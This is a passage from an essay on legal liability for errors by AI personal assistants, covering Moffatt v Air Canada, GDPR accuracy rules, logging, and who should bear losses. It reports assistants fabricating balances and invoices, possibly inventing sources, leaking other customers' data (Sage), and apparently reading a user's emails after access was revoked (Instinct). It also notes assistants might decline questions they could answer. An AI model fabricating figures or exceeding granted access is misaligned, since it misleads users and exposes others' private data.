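| An assistant says the bill is $520, and the customer sends $520 | Probably not, because the customer authorised that amount |
| An assistant says the bill is $520, and the customer cancels a trip to afford it | No, because no money left the account |

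In the last two rows, the customer would have to try to recover the loss from the assistant's maker. A claim like Moffatt's would be possible in principle, but the maker would point to any advice it had given to check the figures. Air Canada's chatbot gave a link to the right policy but no warning that its own answer might be wrong, so a clear warning could make the customer's reliance look less reasonable than Moffatt's.

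The user would also have to show which of three companies made the mistake, and few people would go to that trouble over a $35 fee. The bank may have sent incomplete data, Plaid may have mislabelled a payment, or ChatGPT may have added up the wrong transactions.

### Accuracy under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. An assistant's answer such as "You owe the plumber $520" is information about an identifiable person, so there is a good argument that these duties apply to the answer as well as to the emails behind it. A task force of European data protection authorities said in its 2024 report on ChatGPT that telling users about unreliable output was not enough to meet the accuracy requirement.

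The right to correction works better for errors the company stores than for errors in a single chat answer. If an assistant has saved "rent is $1,200" to its memory and the rent is $1,500, the user can ask for a correction that will improve later answers. When a single chat answer misstates a balance, the bank's record is already right, and correcting the chat history would not refund an overdraft fee that resulted from the error.

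To get compensation for the loss, the user would have to show that the company broke the regulation and that this caused the loss. The company could reply that the law requires reasonable steps, not perfect answers. I think that argument would be much weaker if the product kept misstating balances after complaints than if it did so once. Either way, the user would need evidence of what the assistant read and what it answered.

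### Telling a leak from a fabrication

That evidence is usually in the company's logs, and without it even the basic facts of an incident can be hard to establish. One example involves Instinct, an AI personal assistant in private testing. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account in August 2026. Three hours later the assistant summarised some of her emails.

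The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, says that Instinct continued to access inboxes after users revoked its access. The AI Incident Database's *Instinct* gives a different account of Vo's case. Instinct had searched stored copies of her emails, and the newest stored email was older than the disconnection. Continued access to her Gmail account was not confirmed. The date of the newest email distinguished the two explanations, which matters because the first calls for repairing a connection that does not switch off and the second for deleting stored copies.

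A record that the user does not recognise is just as hard to explain. Landymore reports for Futurism that Sage, an accounting software company, temporarily suspended its AI assistant after the assistant gave out customers' information. A source told The Register that a customer who asked for a list of recent invoices also received data from other customers' accounts.

Suppose a user makes the same request and sees a £2,400 invoice from a company they have never heard of. It might be a stranger's real invoice, which the software has leaked, or the model might have invented it. It might also be the user's own invoice, either forgotten or sent by a supplier under another trading name. The user cannot tell which from the screen. Finding the company online would not prove the invoice is real, because a model can attach an invented amount to a real name. If the user asks where the invoice came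 from, the assistant may invent that answer too.

A useful log would record:

- which account the request came from
- the identifier and owner of every record the search returned
- the text the model received
- the final answer

If the invoice is in the text the model received and belongs to another customer, it is a leak. If nothing the model received contains the supplier or the £2,400, the model most likely fabricated it. The company would then know whether to repair its access controls or its model, and whether it had to tell anyone else. In the EU, a company must generally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the company mistook a leak for a fabrication, the other customer would not learn that a stranger had seen their finances.

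The logs may hold private text, so a company has good reason to limit how long it keeps them. It could keep the record identifiers longer than the contents, and the identifiers would still show whose data the assistant had opened.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and nobody disputed what it said. A screenshot would prove what an assistant told a user about an account, but not why it said it. The *Moffatt* decision suggests one solution. Air Canada was in the best position to show what the bereavement fare would have been, and when it offered no evidence, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could reason the same way about a company that kept no logs or refused to produce them.

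### Who should pay

The main argument for making companies pay is that they can prevent far more errors than users can. A company can test its assistant on invented accounts, display the time of the last sync and record what each search returned, while a user sees only one answer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, argues that a business whose chatbot speaks for it should take responsibility for what the chatbot says. Schneier and Sanders likewise welcome the ruling against Google as a form of accountability. Companies can also insure themselves. According to PYMNTS, Lloyd's of London began offering cover for losses from AI errors in May 2025 through the startup Armilla.

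Anthropic's promise of "straight answers" strengthens this argument, since users who have to check every total against an account statement aren't really getting straight answers.

One argument for holding users responsible is that they have the records. A user can check their balance in a banking app in a few seconds before making a $900 payment, whereas Moffatt had no special reason to doubt an airline on its own fares. The user also chose to connect the assistant, and the bank had no say in its design. If companies had to cover every loss, they might make their assistants decline far more questions, including many they would have answered correctly.

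Some answers should also make anyone suspicious. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites a Reddit post about an AI chat assistant that offered a customer 80% off, after which the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000. Relying on an assistant that reported $40,000 in an account that normally holds $400 would be hard to call reasonable, but nothing about an answer of $1,800 would look wrong.

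I think the argument for company liability is strongest when a bank's assistant misstates the bank's own records. The bank has the right figure, controls the assistant and often charges the fee that results from the error. EVA-Bench gives its worst mark to a misstated fee or balance because callers may act on it. A bank could likewise consider whether a customer may act on an error when deciding which customers to refund without dispute.

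With an outside assistant, a fair split of the loss would depend on whether the answer gave the date of its data. A user who knows that $1,800 was Tuesday's balance and spends it on Friday without checking the account again has taken a known risk. If ChatGPT gave no date, OpenAI left out the detail that would have prompted the user to check.
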